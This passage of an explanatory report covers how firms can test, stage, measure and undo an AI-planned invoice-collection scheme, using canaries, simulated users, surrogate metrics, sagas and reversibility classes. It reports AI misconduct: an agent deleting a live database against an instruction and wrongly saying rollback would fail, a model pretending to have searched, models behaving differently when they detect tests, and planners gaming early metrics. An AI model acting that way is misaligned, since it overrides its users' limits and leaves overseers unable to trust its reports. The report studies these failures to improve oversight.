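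A canary also gives less protection when a single loss makes up most of the possible damage. When each failure is small, a 5% canary limits the damage to about 5% of what a full rollout would cause. But if most of the possible damage is the loss of one customer worth £5 million, a random 5% trial has a 5% chance of including that customer and putting the whole amount at risk. The other 95% of the time, the firm learns nothing about how that customer would react. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the canary limits the worst loss only in the first.

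The rule of three shows why a limit on losses is so important. If a clean trial of *n* units puts the harm rate below 3/*n*, and no single harm can cost more than *M*, the expected loss per unit is below

3*M*/*n*

If the worst outcome of an email is a £100 credit to an offended customer, then after 60 clean emails the expected loss is below £5 per email, or £5,700 for the remaining 1,140, which the firm may find acceptable. If the worst outcome is losing a £5 million customer, the bound is £250,000 per email, which is useless. The firm can make the trial more useful by removing its largest customers from the plan, so that *M* is small for everyone who remains. A person then needs to deal with the large customers separately, as well as with contracts and other one-off acts.

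### Simulated trials

A small firm could use simulation to make up for having too few customers. An AI model can simulate 3,000 customers in an afternoon without affecting any real ones. But the rule of three would then give an upper bound on the harm rate among simulated customers, which is useful only if they behave like real ones.

Researchers have begun to measure the difference. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides it into four parts: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how its environment responds, and how the result is scored. The evidence so far suggests that the agent's behavior is easier to predict than that of the people it deals with.

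OpenAI has run the largest of these tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. AI graders then measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers compared these rates with the rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

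The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its worst error was in predicting how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live one, which better engineering might remove.

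These simulations also reduce the risk that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a detector model to identify test conversations, it flagged at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations and 5.4% of real ones. The rate for simulated deployments was much closer to the rate for real conversations. A firm that suspects its planner of adapting to the review should therefore prefer realistic tests to obvious ones.

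Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because their actions depend on the state of outside systems and can change it. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. A judge trying to pick out the real run then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would have by guessing. This worked for programming, where a copy of the code can respond to commands, but no firm has a similar copy of its customers.

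A live trial can also miss rare disasters, and so can a simulation. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing it.

Business results can be good even if the simulated customers used for testing are not very realistic. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell et al., 2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests new versions of its customer service agents on simulated customers before trying them on real ones. In one live comparison, an agent developed this way raised the share of customers who finished without asking for human support by 4.9 percentage points. In another, a replacement model chosen with the help of simulation raised it by 8.8 points. Yet only 22% of simulated customers wrote 50 words or fewer in a conversation, compared with 89% of real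 ones.

Simulated and live scores had a correlation of 0.74 across four earlier versions, but with so few versions, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The simulator's vendor employs two of the paper's authors, and the live comparisons don't show what Nubank would have achieved without the simulator. Still, Nubank used simulation sensibly, to discard bad versions before a live trial. Alcobaça and colleagues say that side effects and lasting changes to the bank's systems remain untested, because the simulator intercepted any tool call that would have changed something. A reviewer of the invoice plan would mostly need to know about its side effects.

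Two studies replaced simulated customers with real people and kept the tasks the same. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 AI simulators, all playing customers of a shop or an airline, on 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators made the task easier than people did because they gave full information upfront, stayed polite and rarely showed frustration. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Telling one simulator about these faults made some of its behaviour more human but lowered its overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

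*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users can make an agent look either worse or better than it is. The agent succeeded with American users 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Part of the first gap could be luck, since each task had only five simulated runs and an agent can fail five times at a task it sometimes completes, but luck is a poor explanation for the second. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and simulation predicted its results less accurately for the former group. A pilot with simulated users may therefore be least reliable for the customers whom the plan serves worst.

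Participants in both studies were playing a role, and nobody was asking them for money. A debtor's reaction to a collector is probably harder to simulate than a request to return a pair of shoes. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests whether AI models can predict how an environment responds to an action, by checking their predictions against software that carries out the action. It warns that environments with unstated rules, or with no working version to check against, need separate validation. Customer loyalty fits both descriptions, so a simulation of it would need that validation.

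A firm could check its simulator on an old campaign by comparing the simulator's predictions of who complained with the firm's records. The check needs records that weren't used to build the simulator. Until the firm has done this, a simulation that shows harm is a good reason to examine a plan again, but one that shows no harm is weak evidence that the plan is safe.

### Dry runs and cheap first steps

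In a dry run, the executor carries out the plan up to the point where it would affect anyone. For the invoice plan, it would merge records in a copy of the database, write all 1,200 emails to a folder and list the 150 accounts for the collector. The manager could then search the emails for legal threats and check the list against recent payments. A dry run would be hard to justify skipping, because it covers every customer and removes much of the uncertainty about how the executor will interpret the plan.

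A dry run doesn't show how customers will respond, and it becomes less realistic with each step because later steps depend on those responses. For example, the collector's list should leave out anyone who pays after the reminder, but in a dry run nobody receives the reminder. Software teams have a similar technique called traffic teeing, in which they send a copy of real requests to the new version and discard its responses. Google cautions that this doesn't adequately reveal risks in systems that keep state, where one request can change the result of the next.

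The firm could also begin with whichever reversible step would tell it most about whether to continue. The plan's order is convenient for the executor, but the firm wouldn't find out whether customers will accept 30-day terms, which is the most important question, until after the emails had gone out. It could first offer 200 customers a small discount for paying within 30 days and let them return to their old terms at any time. If hardly anyone accepts, the firm will have learned before the emails go out that compulsory 30-day terms are likely to be unpopular.

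However, customers' responses to an offer may not show how they would respond to a demand, and those who accept the offer may be the ones who would have paid early anyway. The steps that are easiest to reverse often reveal the least about the steps that are hard to reverse. The credit controller could also spend two days checking the 150 accounts for disputed invoices before the collector sees them. This would test the assumption that all these customers owe the money, without affecting any of them.

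## Measuring whether harm was done

A trial on a few customers protects the rest only if somebody notices when it goes wrong. Software teams usually have the metrics to detect this before they write the change. For an AI-generated plan, somebody first has to decide what would count as harm, then find a way to observe it early enough to act.

### What makes a good canary metric

Google has three requirements for a canary metric. It should indicate a real problem in the service. It should be representative, so that a few unusual machines don't determine the result. Any movement in it should be attributable to the software change.

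Error rate and latency (the time a request takes) meet all three. A user whose request fails, or takes ten times as long as usual, clearly has a problem. Every request produces both measurements within seconds, so a busy service soon has a large sample. The monitoring system can also attribute each failure to the version that handled the request. Processor use is a worse metric because it can rise without affecting any user, and other programs on the same machine can raise it. Google warns that operators may start to ignore or disable a canary process that relies on noisy metrics.

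Even error counts need some interpretation. A "page not found" error may mean that a user followed a bad link or that the server has wrongly stopped providing the page. Google leaves these errors out of the comparison and separately checks that a known page still loads.

The invoice plan's metric, cash collected within 30 days, does badly on all three requirements. It can rise while customers are preparing to leave, a few large payments can dominate it, and it also rises when customers merely pay sooner. If the firm invoices £1 million a month, cutting payment terms from 60 days to 30 brings about £1 million forward by a month, once, without any new sales. If the executor applies the new terms to invoices already sent, much of that money may arrive within the 30-day measurement period and make the plan look successful.

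A firm that applies the plan to every customer at once can only compare results from before and after the change. If customers always pay slowly in December and catch up in January, a plan that starts on 1 January will seem to work even if the emails have no effect. Software teams that replace a whole system at once run the same risk. They also expose every user to any fault, and Google notes that recovery may take about as long as it would with a small canary.

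A metric can also mislead if it covers time before the change. In an example from Google, a team judges a 30-minute canary on errors per hour, so errors from before the release count against the new version. A firm that checked its annual retention rate one week into a trial would have the opposite problem, because about 51 of the 52 weeks in the figure would predate the trial and hide almost any early losses.

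### Late, unmeasured and undefined harm

The firm already measures some harm, such as lost renewals, but it gets the results late. To act in time, it has to slow the plan down or find an earlier sign that predicts the losses.

Other harm is measurable but goes unnoticed because nobody measures it. The firm could count the hours its sales staff spend calming angry customers, or ask the debt collector for recordings of its calls. This kind of harm often falls on people outside the trial. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) point out in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that an experiment that divides users into groups is unsuited to measuring effects on advertisers. Similarly, a trial that tracks customers' payments would not reveal that some customers paid the firm by delaying payment to their own suppliers.

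Measurement cannot settle whether the firm should count those suppliers' losses as harm. Some people would call the losses a cost of the plan, and others would say they are not the firm's concern. Until someone with the authority to decide does so, the firm has nothing to measure, and a report of "no harm found" has no clear meaning.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) makes a related distinction between closed and open tasks. In a closed task, someone has settled in advance what counts as a valid result, so a checker largely exists before the work starts. Chess is an example, and the price lookup comes close because a test can compare each price with the correct one. An open task may leave unsettled what the request means, which evidence is admissible, which methods are allowed, and who has the authority to act.

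Checking the invoice plan would involve all four. The sales team may know that some "late" invoices are in dispute. The accounts team knows whether the payment records are current, and a lawyer would have to say what the collector is legally allowed to do. The finance manager may not have the authority to shorten terms that a sales director negotiated. No single person or system can verify the whole plan, and some of the necessary knowledge is outside the firm.

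Armesto and Kolb predict that giving a model more time to search for an answer will help mainly with closed tasks. With open tasks, the model may produce fluent work on a problem nobody has properly specified. This seems plausible, but the paper is a conceptual proposal with no new experiments, and both authors are executives at a company that develops such systems. Their framework mainly addresses whether an action is authorised, and they acknowledge that a harmful policy can authorise harmful actions. The firm could therefore still lose customers after settling all four questions and following its own rules exactly.

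### How much harm happens before a stop

A simple model shows why late measurement matters so much:

harm before a stop ≈ rate of harm × (detection delay + response time)

The faulty release in Google's example fails 20% of the requests it receives in a 5% canary. In a service that receives 1,000 requests a second, that causes 10 failures a second. If monitoring takes five minutes to detect the problem and rollback takes another minute, 3,600 requests fail. Without a canary, the same fault and delays would cause 72,000 failures.

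For a plan, the rate has to be the rate at which the plan causes harm, and that harm may not appear until much later. Suppose the firm moves its 4,000 customers to 30-day terms in four weekly stages of 1,000. The new terms will eventually drive away 2% of them, and for simplicity all contracts come up for renewal 12 months after the change. Each stage then causes the loss of 20 customers, but the firm sees no losses for a year.

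All four stages finish within a month, and each one looks fine because no customer has had a chance to leave yet. When the first losses appear, the firm has already done all the harm the plan could do, and 80 customers are leaving or about to leave. The total is 80, rather than the 1,040 that 20 customers a week for 52 weeks would give, because the plan has reached every customer by the end of the fourth week. Staging made no difference here, since a single release to all 4,000 would also have lost 80. Reversing the policy in a day instead of a week wouldn't help either if the warning takes a year.

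The firm could wait for the outcome after each stage. It would then lose only 20 customers before it could stop, but the full process would take four years if the terms were harmless. By the fourth year, its customers and competitors might have changed so much that the first year's results were a poor guide. Waiting a year after the first stage and then releasing the rest together would be a reasonable compromise, though a firm that needs cash this quarter may not be able to wait that long.

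Renewals are probably spread over the year, so the firm could instead start with customers whose contracts end in the next two or three months and learn something from their decisions before it goes further. However, these customers will have had the new terms only briefly, and some may renew before they receive an invoice under them.

### Using early signs to predict late outcomes

A surrogate measure is something measured early to predict a later outcome. In cancer research, for example, tumour size may stand in for survival. A good surrogate would shorten the detection delay from a year to perhaps a month. For the invoice plan, candidates include complaints, smaller orders and requests to see the contract's cancellation clause.

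It isn't enough for the surrogate to be correlated with the outcome. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition. Once the surrogate is known, knowing who received the treatment must give no further information about the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Suppose two customers have made the same number of complaints and ordered the same amount since the change, but only one was moved to 30-day terms. If complaints and orders together are a valid surrogate for renewal, both customers are equally likely to renew. If the customer on 30-day terms is more likely to leave, the new terms also drive customers away in a way that complaints and orders don't capture. For example, a customer might resent the terms but say nothing, order as usual, and leave at renewal.

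A hidden common cause of the early measure and the late outcome can also invalidate a surrogate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that this can happen even if the treatment's whole effect passes through the early measure. On a website, for example, people with a lot of free time click more and stay longer. A change that gets everyone to click more won't give them more free time, so a prediction based on past users will overstate the change's effect on how long they stay. The early measure can improve while the late outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

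In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measures into one prediction of a late outcome. They use older data to estimate how the measures relate to that outcome, then apply that relationship to the people in a new experiment. In the simplest version, they multiply the treatment's effect on each early measure by that measure's weight in the prediction and add the results.

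Suppose the firm's records show that, other things equal, a customer who complains is 20 percentage points less likely to renew, and one whose orders fall sharply is 30 points less likely. In a trial, the new terms raise the share of customers who complain by 5 points and the share whose orders fall by 4. The predicted effect on renewals is

(0.05 × −20) + (0.04 × −30) = −2.2 percentage points

The prediction is valid only under three assumptions. The trial must compare similar groups, which random assignment provides. The early measures must satisfy Prentice's condition. The relationship in the old data must hold for the people in the trial, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. If most past complaints were about late deliveries, which the firm could fix, the old data may be a poor guide to what customers do when they complain about payment terms.

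Athey and colleagues tested the method on a randomised trial of a Californian job programme for welfare recipients. They estimated the index from three locations, predicted the programme's effect in a fourth, Riverside, and compared the prediction with nine years of actual results. The programme had raised the average employment rate there by 6.4 percentage points.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
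|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The benefit faded, so anyone who assumed after six quarters that the effect so far would last would have estimated nearly twice the true figure. The index came very close at that point, but after one quarter it was badly wrong. Its standard error of only 0.3 points didn't reveal the problem, because the standard error reflects chance variation between people and can't show that an assumption is false.

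The researchers knew that six quarters were enough because they had all nine years of results. Normally, the early measures come from the trial and the late outcomes come from somewhere else, and researchers can't tell from such data whether Prentice's condition and comparability hold. Athey and colleagues therefore recommend building a library of indices that have predicted known results across several studies. A firm that runs many similar reminder campaigns could build a similar library, but this is much harder for a plan it has never tried.

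### Two cases where the early measure misled

Showing more adverts on a page of search results tends to raise revenue at first. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, who worked on Google's search adverts, wanted to know whether users would later learn to ignore the adverts. This was hard to measure because seasonal changes and other updates moved the immediate effect by more than the slow change the researchers were looking for.

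The researchers solved this mainly by redesigning the experiment. One group of users saw the altered adverts for a long period while a control group saw the usual ones, and then both groups saw the same adverts. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked came from what the first group had learned. To measure this learning without waiting until the end, the researchers also showed the altered adverts to a second group, picked afresh each day, and compared it with the long-exposed group. Almost all of the second group's past experience was with the usual adverts.

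Users' willingness to click rose or fell with the quality of the adverts they had seen, approaching a new level along a fairly regular curve. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes how Google used these results to predict long-term effects from short-term measures, including an advert's relevance and the quality of the page it led to. Google then cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reports that this benefited both users and the business. Google is assessing its own decision here, but a company that earns its money from adverts would need a strong reason to show half as many.

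Google's surrogate worked but took considerable effort to build. Each long-term study usually ran the altered adverts for about three months and gave the model a single data point, so Hohnhold and colleagues were working with "extremely small data at Google". The model also worked less well for changes to the user interface. The invoice firm could use the same design by returning its trial customers to 60-day terms after a few months and checking whether they still order less than the control group. It could hardly repeat the experiment often enough to build a predictive model.

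In medicine, a misleading surrogate has led to deaths. Heart attack survivors are at greater risk of sudden death if they have frequent extra heartbeats. Some drugs suppress these heartbeats, and the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* describes a study designed to test whether suppressing them prevents deaths. The researchers first checked whether one of three drugs suppressed each patient's extra beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), a drug worked in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and only those patients were then assigned to a drug or a placebo.

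After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients (7.7%) taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 (3.0%) taking a placebo, or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

A gate that relied on the early measure would have let these drugs through for every patient in the comparison, because the researchers had selected people whose extra heartbeats the drugs suppressed. The extra beats were a real warning sign, but the drugs evidently also affected survival in some other way. Without the placebo group, doctors could easily have attributed the 7.7% death rate to the disease, because they expect some heart patients to die.

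### How often early results mislead

These cases are famous partly because they are surprising, and early results are probably a better guide in most others. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, drawn mainly from 15 online platforms. The participants largely agreed that an effect that is good in the short run seldom turns bad in the long run, or the reverse. The simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the outcome itself, was often hard to improve on.

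*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares conclusions from 14 and 63 days of data in 200 experiments at Netflix. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but the 14-day data identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that had a clear benefit at 63 days. Overall agreement can be high despite these misses if most changes have no clear effect at either date. Even 63 days is short compared with a yearly contract.

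The invoice firm should be more worried by the exceptions than reassured by the average. Sigerson and colleagues list three areas where reversals are more common: changes to the quality of content, pricing experiments, and games that press players for money, which raises revenue at first but then drives players away. The invoice plan resembles the last two because it presses customers for money and changes the terms on which they buy. Early measurements of the outcome also work poorly for rare, one-time events such as a contract renewal.

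The early effects of a change can slowly reverse, as happened twice at Facebook. The company removed several quality controls, including one against clickbait, from the ranking of some users' feeds. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Conversely, when Facebook sent some users only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first and more after a year. Gating either change on its results after a month would have led to the wrong decision.

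The evidence that early and late results usually agree is also biased, because teams tend to end experiments early if the results are very bad and so have few long-term observations of harmful changes. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce, and warn that a surrogate usually works only for the class of change on which it was tested. One participant said that a team may find ways to raise the early measure that break its link with the outcome. A planner rewarded for that measure might do the same.

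### What a gate can require

A gate can't make renewals happen sooner, but it can require the planner to state what harm the plan might do, how it would show, and who would notice. For the invoice plan, a first version might look like this:

| Possible harm | Earliest sign | Observer | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly merged customers | A customer disputes a balance | Credit controller | Days to weeks |
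| Offensive or mistaken emails | Replies and phone calls | Sales staff | Days |
| Customers leave over shorter terms | Smaller orders, then lost renewals | Sales director | One to twelve months |
| The collector mistreats debtors | Complaints or call recordings | Someone outside the finance team | Weeks, or never |

Before the plan starts, the firm should agree on this list and on the results that would stop the plan. Otherwise, people who have already seen the cash come in may decide that a few lost customers were to be expected. The observers should preferably be people the firm doesn't judge on cash collected. A reviewer can also ask the credit controller or a sales manager to add harms that the planner left out.

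An empty report may only mean that nobody checked. If nobody has listened to the collector's calls, the entry for mistreatment should be "unknown", not "none". Some measures can wait until after the first stage. Google suggests judging a small first canary on the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, and adding subtler metrics as the release grows. The firm could judge its first 60 emails on wrong balances and angry replies, and start checking order sizes a month later.

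A comparison group is useful even after the firm has applied the plan to everyone else. The firm could keep a random 400 of its 4,000 customers on 60-day terms for a year. Those 400 would pay about a month later than the others, which has a cost, and customers who heard about the difference might object. But the firm would learn whether the shorter terms drove customers away, and whether complaints or smaller orders had predicted those losses. Sigerson and colleagues say that even a few long experiments are very valuable for checking a surrogate. If around 90% of customers normally renew, the two groups' renewal rates would differ by more than 1.6 percentage points about a third of the time by chance alone. The firm could therefore expect to detect a serious loss of customers, but could easily miss a small one.

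Where nobody has a usable measure of harm, a firm can still limit how many people the plan affects. Armesto and Kolb propose that the more severe an action's possible consequences, the more confident a system should be that the action is allowed before acting alone. A firm can apply the same principle to measurement, and let a plan reach large numbers of people only where it has a way of noticing harm to them. If it can't tell how the debt collector affects its reputation, it might send the collector 10 accounts this year instead of 150 and interview some of those customers afterwards. If the average debt is £2,000, holding back the other 140 accounts leaves £280,000 uncollected for now, and a firm that is short of cash may reasonably decide to risk sending all 150.

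## Undoing what was done

A firm that risks sending all 150 accounts to the collector may soon find that some of the debts were in dispute. Finding this out helps only if the firm can still correct some of the mistakes. A software team would normally restore the old version, but few steps of a plan have an old version to restore, and other people may have acted on them by the time the firm finds the mistakes.

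### What rollback does for weak review

Software teams can tolerate reviewers who miss most faults because rollback limits the damage from each one. At 1,000 requests a second, the faulty canary release in Google's example causes 3,600 failed requests if detection takes five minutes and rollback takes one. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a year, 16 of them equally faulty, and its reviewers catch two. The other 14 cause 50,400 failed requests. At the same traffic, a service that promises to answer 99.9% of requests can fail about 31.5 million a year and still keep that promise, so the missed faults use less than 0.2% of the error budget.

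Now suppose the old version no longer works, so the canary's users have to stay on the faulty release for a day while a developer writes a fix. The reviewers are just as good as before, but each fault they miss now causes about 867,000 failures, about 240 times as many. The 14 missed faults together use 38% of the budget. Better review was hardly worthwhile when the old version still worked, but now it may be the most useful improvement the team could make.

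### Where rollback fails in software

Restoring old code doesn't undo what the new code did while it ran. Suppose a new price lookup offers a £100 coat for £10. Rollback corrects the price within a minute, but the orders already placed remain in the database. The shop has to honour them at a loss or cancel them and annoy the customers. If the release also emailed the offer to subscribers, rollback can't recall those emails.

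Data migrations, which change how a database stores its records, cause a similar problem inside the system. A team might split each customer's address into street, town and postcode, then delete the original line. The old code still looks for that line, so restoring the code alone would break the service. The team could also restore a database backup from before the migration, but it would lose every order placed since.

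Experienced teams therefore spread a migration over several releases. They add the new columns, keep filling in the old one for some weeks, and delete it only once nothing reads it. This lets them go back to the old layout for most of the process, though it takes extra work and means storing the data twice. The final deletion is still hard to reverse, but by then the team has weeks of evidence that the new layout works.

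### Compensation and sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem worked on a related problem in their 1987 paper *Sagas*. A database can group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect as a whole or not at all, and the database can cancel it at any point before it finishes. But a transaction that runs for hours may keep other users away from the records it is using. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting it into a series of short transactions, each permanent as soon as it finishes, and pairing each with a compensating transaction that offsets it. They called the series a saga. If a saga of steps T₁ to Tₙ fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

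T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

The system should therefore end up with every step complete or with every completed step compensated.

A compensation doesn't necessarily return the database to its earlier state. In one of the paper's examples, a step reserves a seat on a flight, and its compensation cancels the reservation by subtracting one from the number of reservations. It can't restore the earlier number, because other passengers may have booked since.

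The invoice plan is structured like a saga. If the firm abandoned it after the fourth step, it would withdraw the accounts from the collector, restore the 60-day terms, apologise for the emails and separate the merged records. The order matters because separating the records first might leave the collector holding a debt against an account number that no longer exists.

However, the guarantee holds only if every step has a compensation that works. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of research on agents that keep information between sessions, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out that attempts to apply sagas to AI agents assume somebody has already written the compensations, and that this assumption fails when an action has an irreversible external effect. A compensation is also a new action with its own risks. For example, an apology to all 1,200 late payers would make some of them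 realize they had something to object to.

### Five classes of reversibility

The choice between "can undo" and "can't undo" is too crude for most plans. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes for the actions of AI agents:

| Class | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent |
| R1 | Restorable | The agent can restore the exact prior state |
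| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent, at a limited and knowable cost |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort |
| R4 | Irreversible | The action discloses information, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate |

An action's least reversible effect decides its class, and an action that the scheme doesn't recognise counts as R4.

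Exact restoration, which R1 requires, has three conditions. Somebody must have recorded the prior state in full. The agent must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help. And nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every change to the customer database might meet the first condition, but it would be little use to an agent without permission to edit old records, and no use once a customer has received a statement with the wrong balance.

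The classes don't measure how much harm an action does. Sending a correct reminder to a customer who expected one is irreversible but harmless, while a compensable action can cause someone days of trouble before the compensation arrives.

Waghmare and Sufi also drafted a registry of 536 tools that agents can use through 20 software servers. They labelled 333 of the tools R0, mostly because they only read information. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 (57%) R4. The registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it, so the 57% doesn't measure how many of agents' changes are irreversible. AI systems helped draft the labels.

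The labels are still quite uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi selected 150 tools for review. Sufi rated 148 of them with AI assistance, and 75 of his ratings (51%) matched the registry. For 139 of the tools, he approved batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. The review is therefore not an independent check, and the match rate does not measure the registry's accuracy.

Sufi rated tools less reversible than the registry did in 67 cases and more reversible in 6. He agreed with 30 of the 34 R4 labels but only 1 of the 31 R1 labels. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, where the ratings differed most, so its 51% agreement understates agreement across the registry. Weighting by the number of tools in each class gives about 74% for all tools and 60% for those that change something. These ratings suggest that the claim most in need of testing is that an agent can restore what it changed.

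Some tools may not have a single correct class. In one experiment, researchers typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore function. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in a rich-text editor. Closing a tab may therefore be reversible or may destroy unsaved work, depending on the browser and the page.

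### Restoring the past and losing later work

Even a perfect copy of the prior state can be dangerous to restore. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a text file, after which another writer sometimes changed the file too. They then tried three ways of undoing the first edit, with four versions of the file each. All four versions gave the same results:

| Later change by someone else | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has changed it | Remove only the agent's edit |
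|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Later change lost | No undo; left to a person | Agent's edit removed, later change kept |
| On the same line | Later change lost | No undo; left to a person | No undo; left to a person |

Restoring the whole file always brought back the original text, so a check that compared the result with the original would have reported success and missed the loss of a colleague's work.

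The same thing happened with a database. The agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and the undo procedure deleted the table. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, but the other user's row was gone. In Git, which programmers use to record versions of their code, a colleague added a version after the agent's, and the undo command then stepped back by one version. This removed the colleague's version from the top of the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk.

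The researchers built these cases to probe particular weaknesses, so the results show that such losses can happen, but not how often. The changes also arrived one at a time. In a busy office, someone may be editing a record while an undo runs, which would presumably make recovery harder.

Suppose the firm merges its duplicate customer records on Monday and discovers on Thursday that some of the merges were wrong. By then, 60 customers have paid. Restoring the copy of the database made before the merge would bring back the separate records, but it would also erase the records of those 60 payments. The second step of the plan would then send each of those customers a demand for payment.

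The firm could instead reverse only the bad merges. This works well for a record that nobody has used since the merge, but if a payment has arrived on a wrongly merged record, someone has to find out which of the two customers sent it. Such conflicts become more common the longer a mistake goes undiscovered, making the mistake harder to undo.

### When an agent misjudges recovery

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, which provides online coding tools. By his public account, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, although he had told it to make no further changes without permission. The agent reported that rollback would not work, but Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable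 and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

The agent was wrong about a fact it could have tested. A user who believed it might have spent weeks rebuilding data that was still there. The opposite error, made before the action, would be worse, because an agent that wrongly expected a backup to exist would have less reason to hesitate. We can't tell from one case how often agents misjudge recovery, but this case is a good reason to base a step's class on a successful trial restore rather than on the executor's opinion.

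### Effects outside the system

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a security architecture for agents that saves the state of a file or other resource before any destructive action. One of its principles is that "No action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible." The paper makes an exception for effects on external systems, such as sent emails, published messages and calls to other companies' services, which may be impossible to reverse. For these, the design has to rely on checks before execution.

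With this exception, the principle is nearly true by definition, because a system can restore whatever it fully controls. It is still a useful engineering rule, since many agents today delete files without saving a copy. But three of the four steps in the invoice plan have their main effects outside the firm's control, and the rule does not guarantee that those effects can be undone.

Saved copies are also temporary. By default, Fokou's software keeps 100 copies for up to 30 days. If it saved one copy for each of 400 merges, the first 300 would be deleted before the step finished. If a customer noticed the mistake after six weeks, none of the copies would be left. The firm could raise both limits, but it would pay for more storage and keep more old personal data.

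Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works in their survey describe any rollback mechanism for agents. That count combines three different abilities: correcting an agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. The researchers describe the last as the rarest. Their survey covers research on agents with lasting memory and includes little about businesses, which have long had procedures for refunds and returns. An executor could use those procedures if the firm gave it access, but they mostly depend on the other party's cooperation.

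Restoring the agent itself can make matters worse. If an agent crashes and restarts from a saved point, it may have no record of a payment it made after that point. It then writes a slightly different request for the same payment, and the bank treats that request as new. Ding and colleagues therefore warn that a restart may repeat irreversible effects unless it takes account of those that have already happened.

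### Recovering from an interrupted step

An executor can repeat an action without crashing. Suppose it sends an account to the collector, the collector accepts it, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the executor gets an error. If it tries again, the collector may open two cases for the same debt. But if it gives up after an attempt that really did fail, the collector will have no case for the debt.

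*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents handle this situation. It ran each task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault. Comparing the two runs shows whether an agent failed because it couldn't recover or because it couldn't do the task in the first place. The main experiment tested two small open-weight models on 12 simulated business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or sending a bank transfer. In each faulty run, the remote system carried out an action but its confirmation never arrived.

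The agents completed 2,406 of 2,880 tasks (84%) when no fault occurred, but only 1,124 of those 2,406 (47%) when the confirmation went missing. With simple retrying, 53% of all faulty runs had a duplicate effect, such as a second charge. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did about as well as the small models on normal runs, but with simple retrying they recovered in only about 21% of the cases they could otherwise complete.

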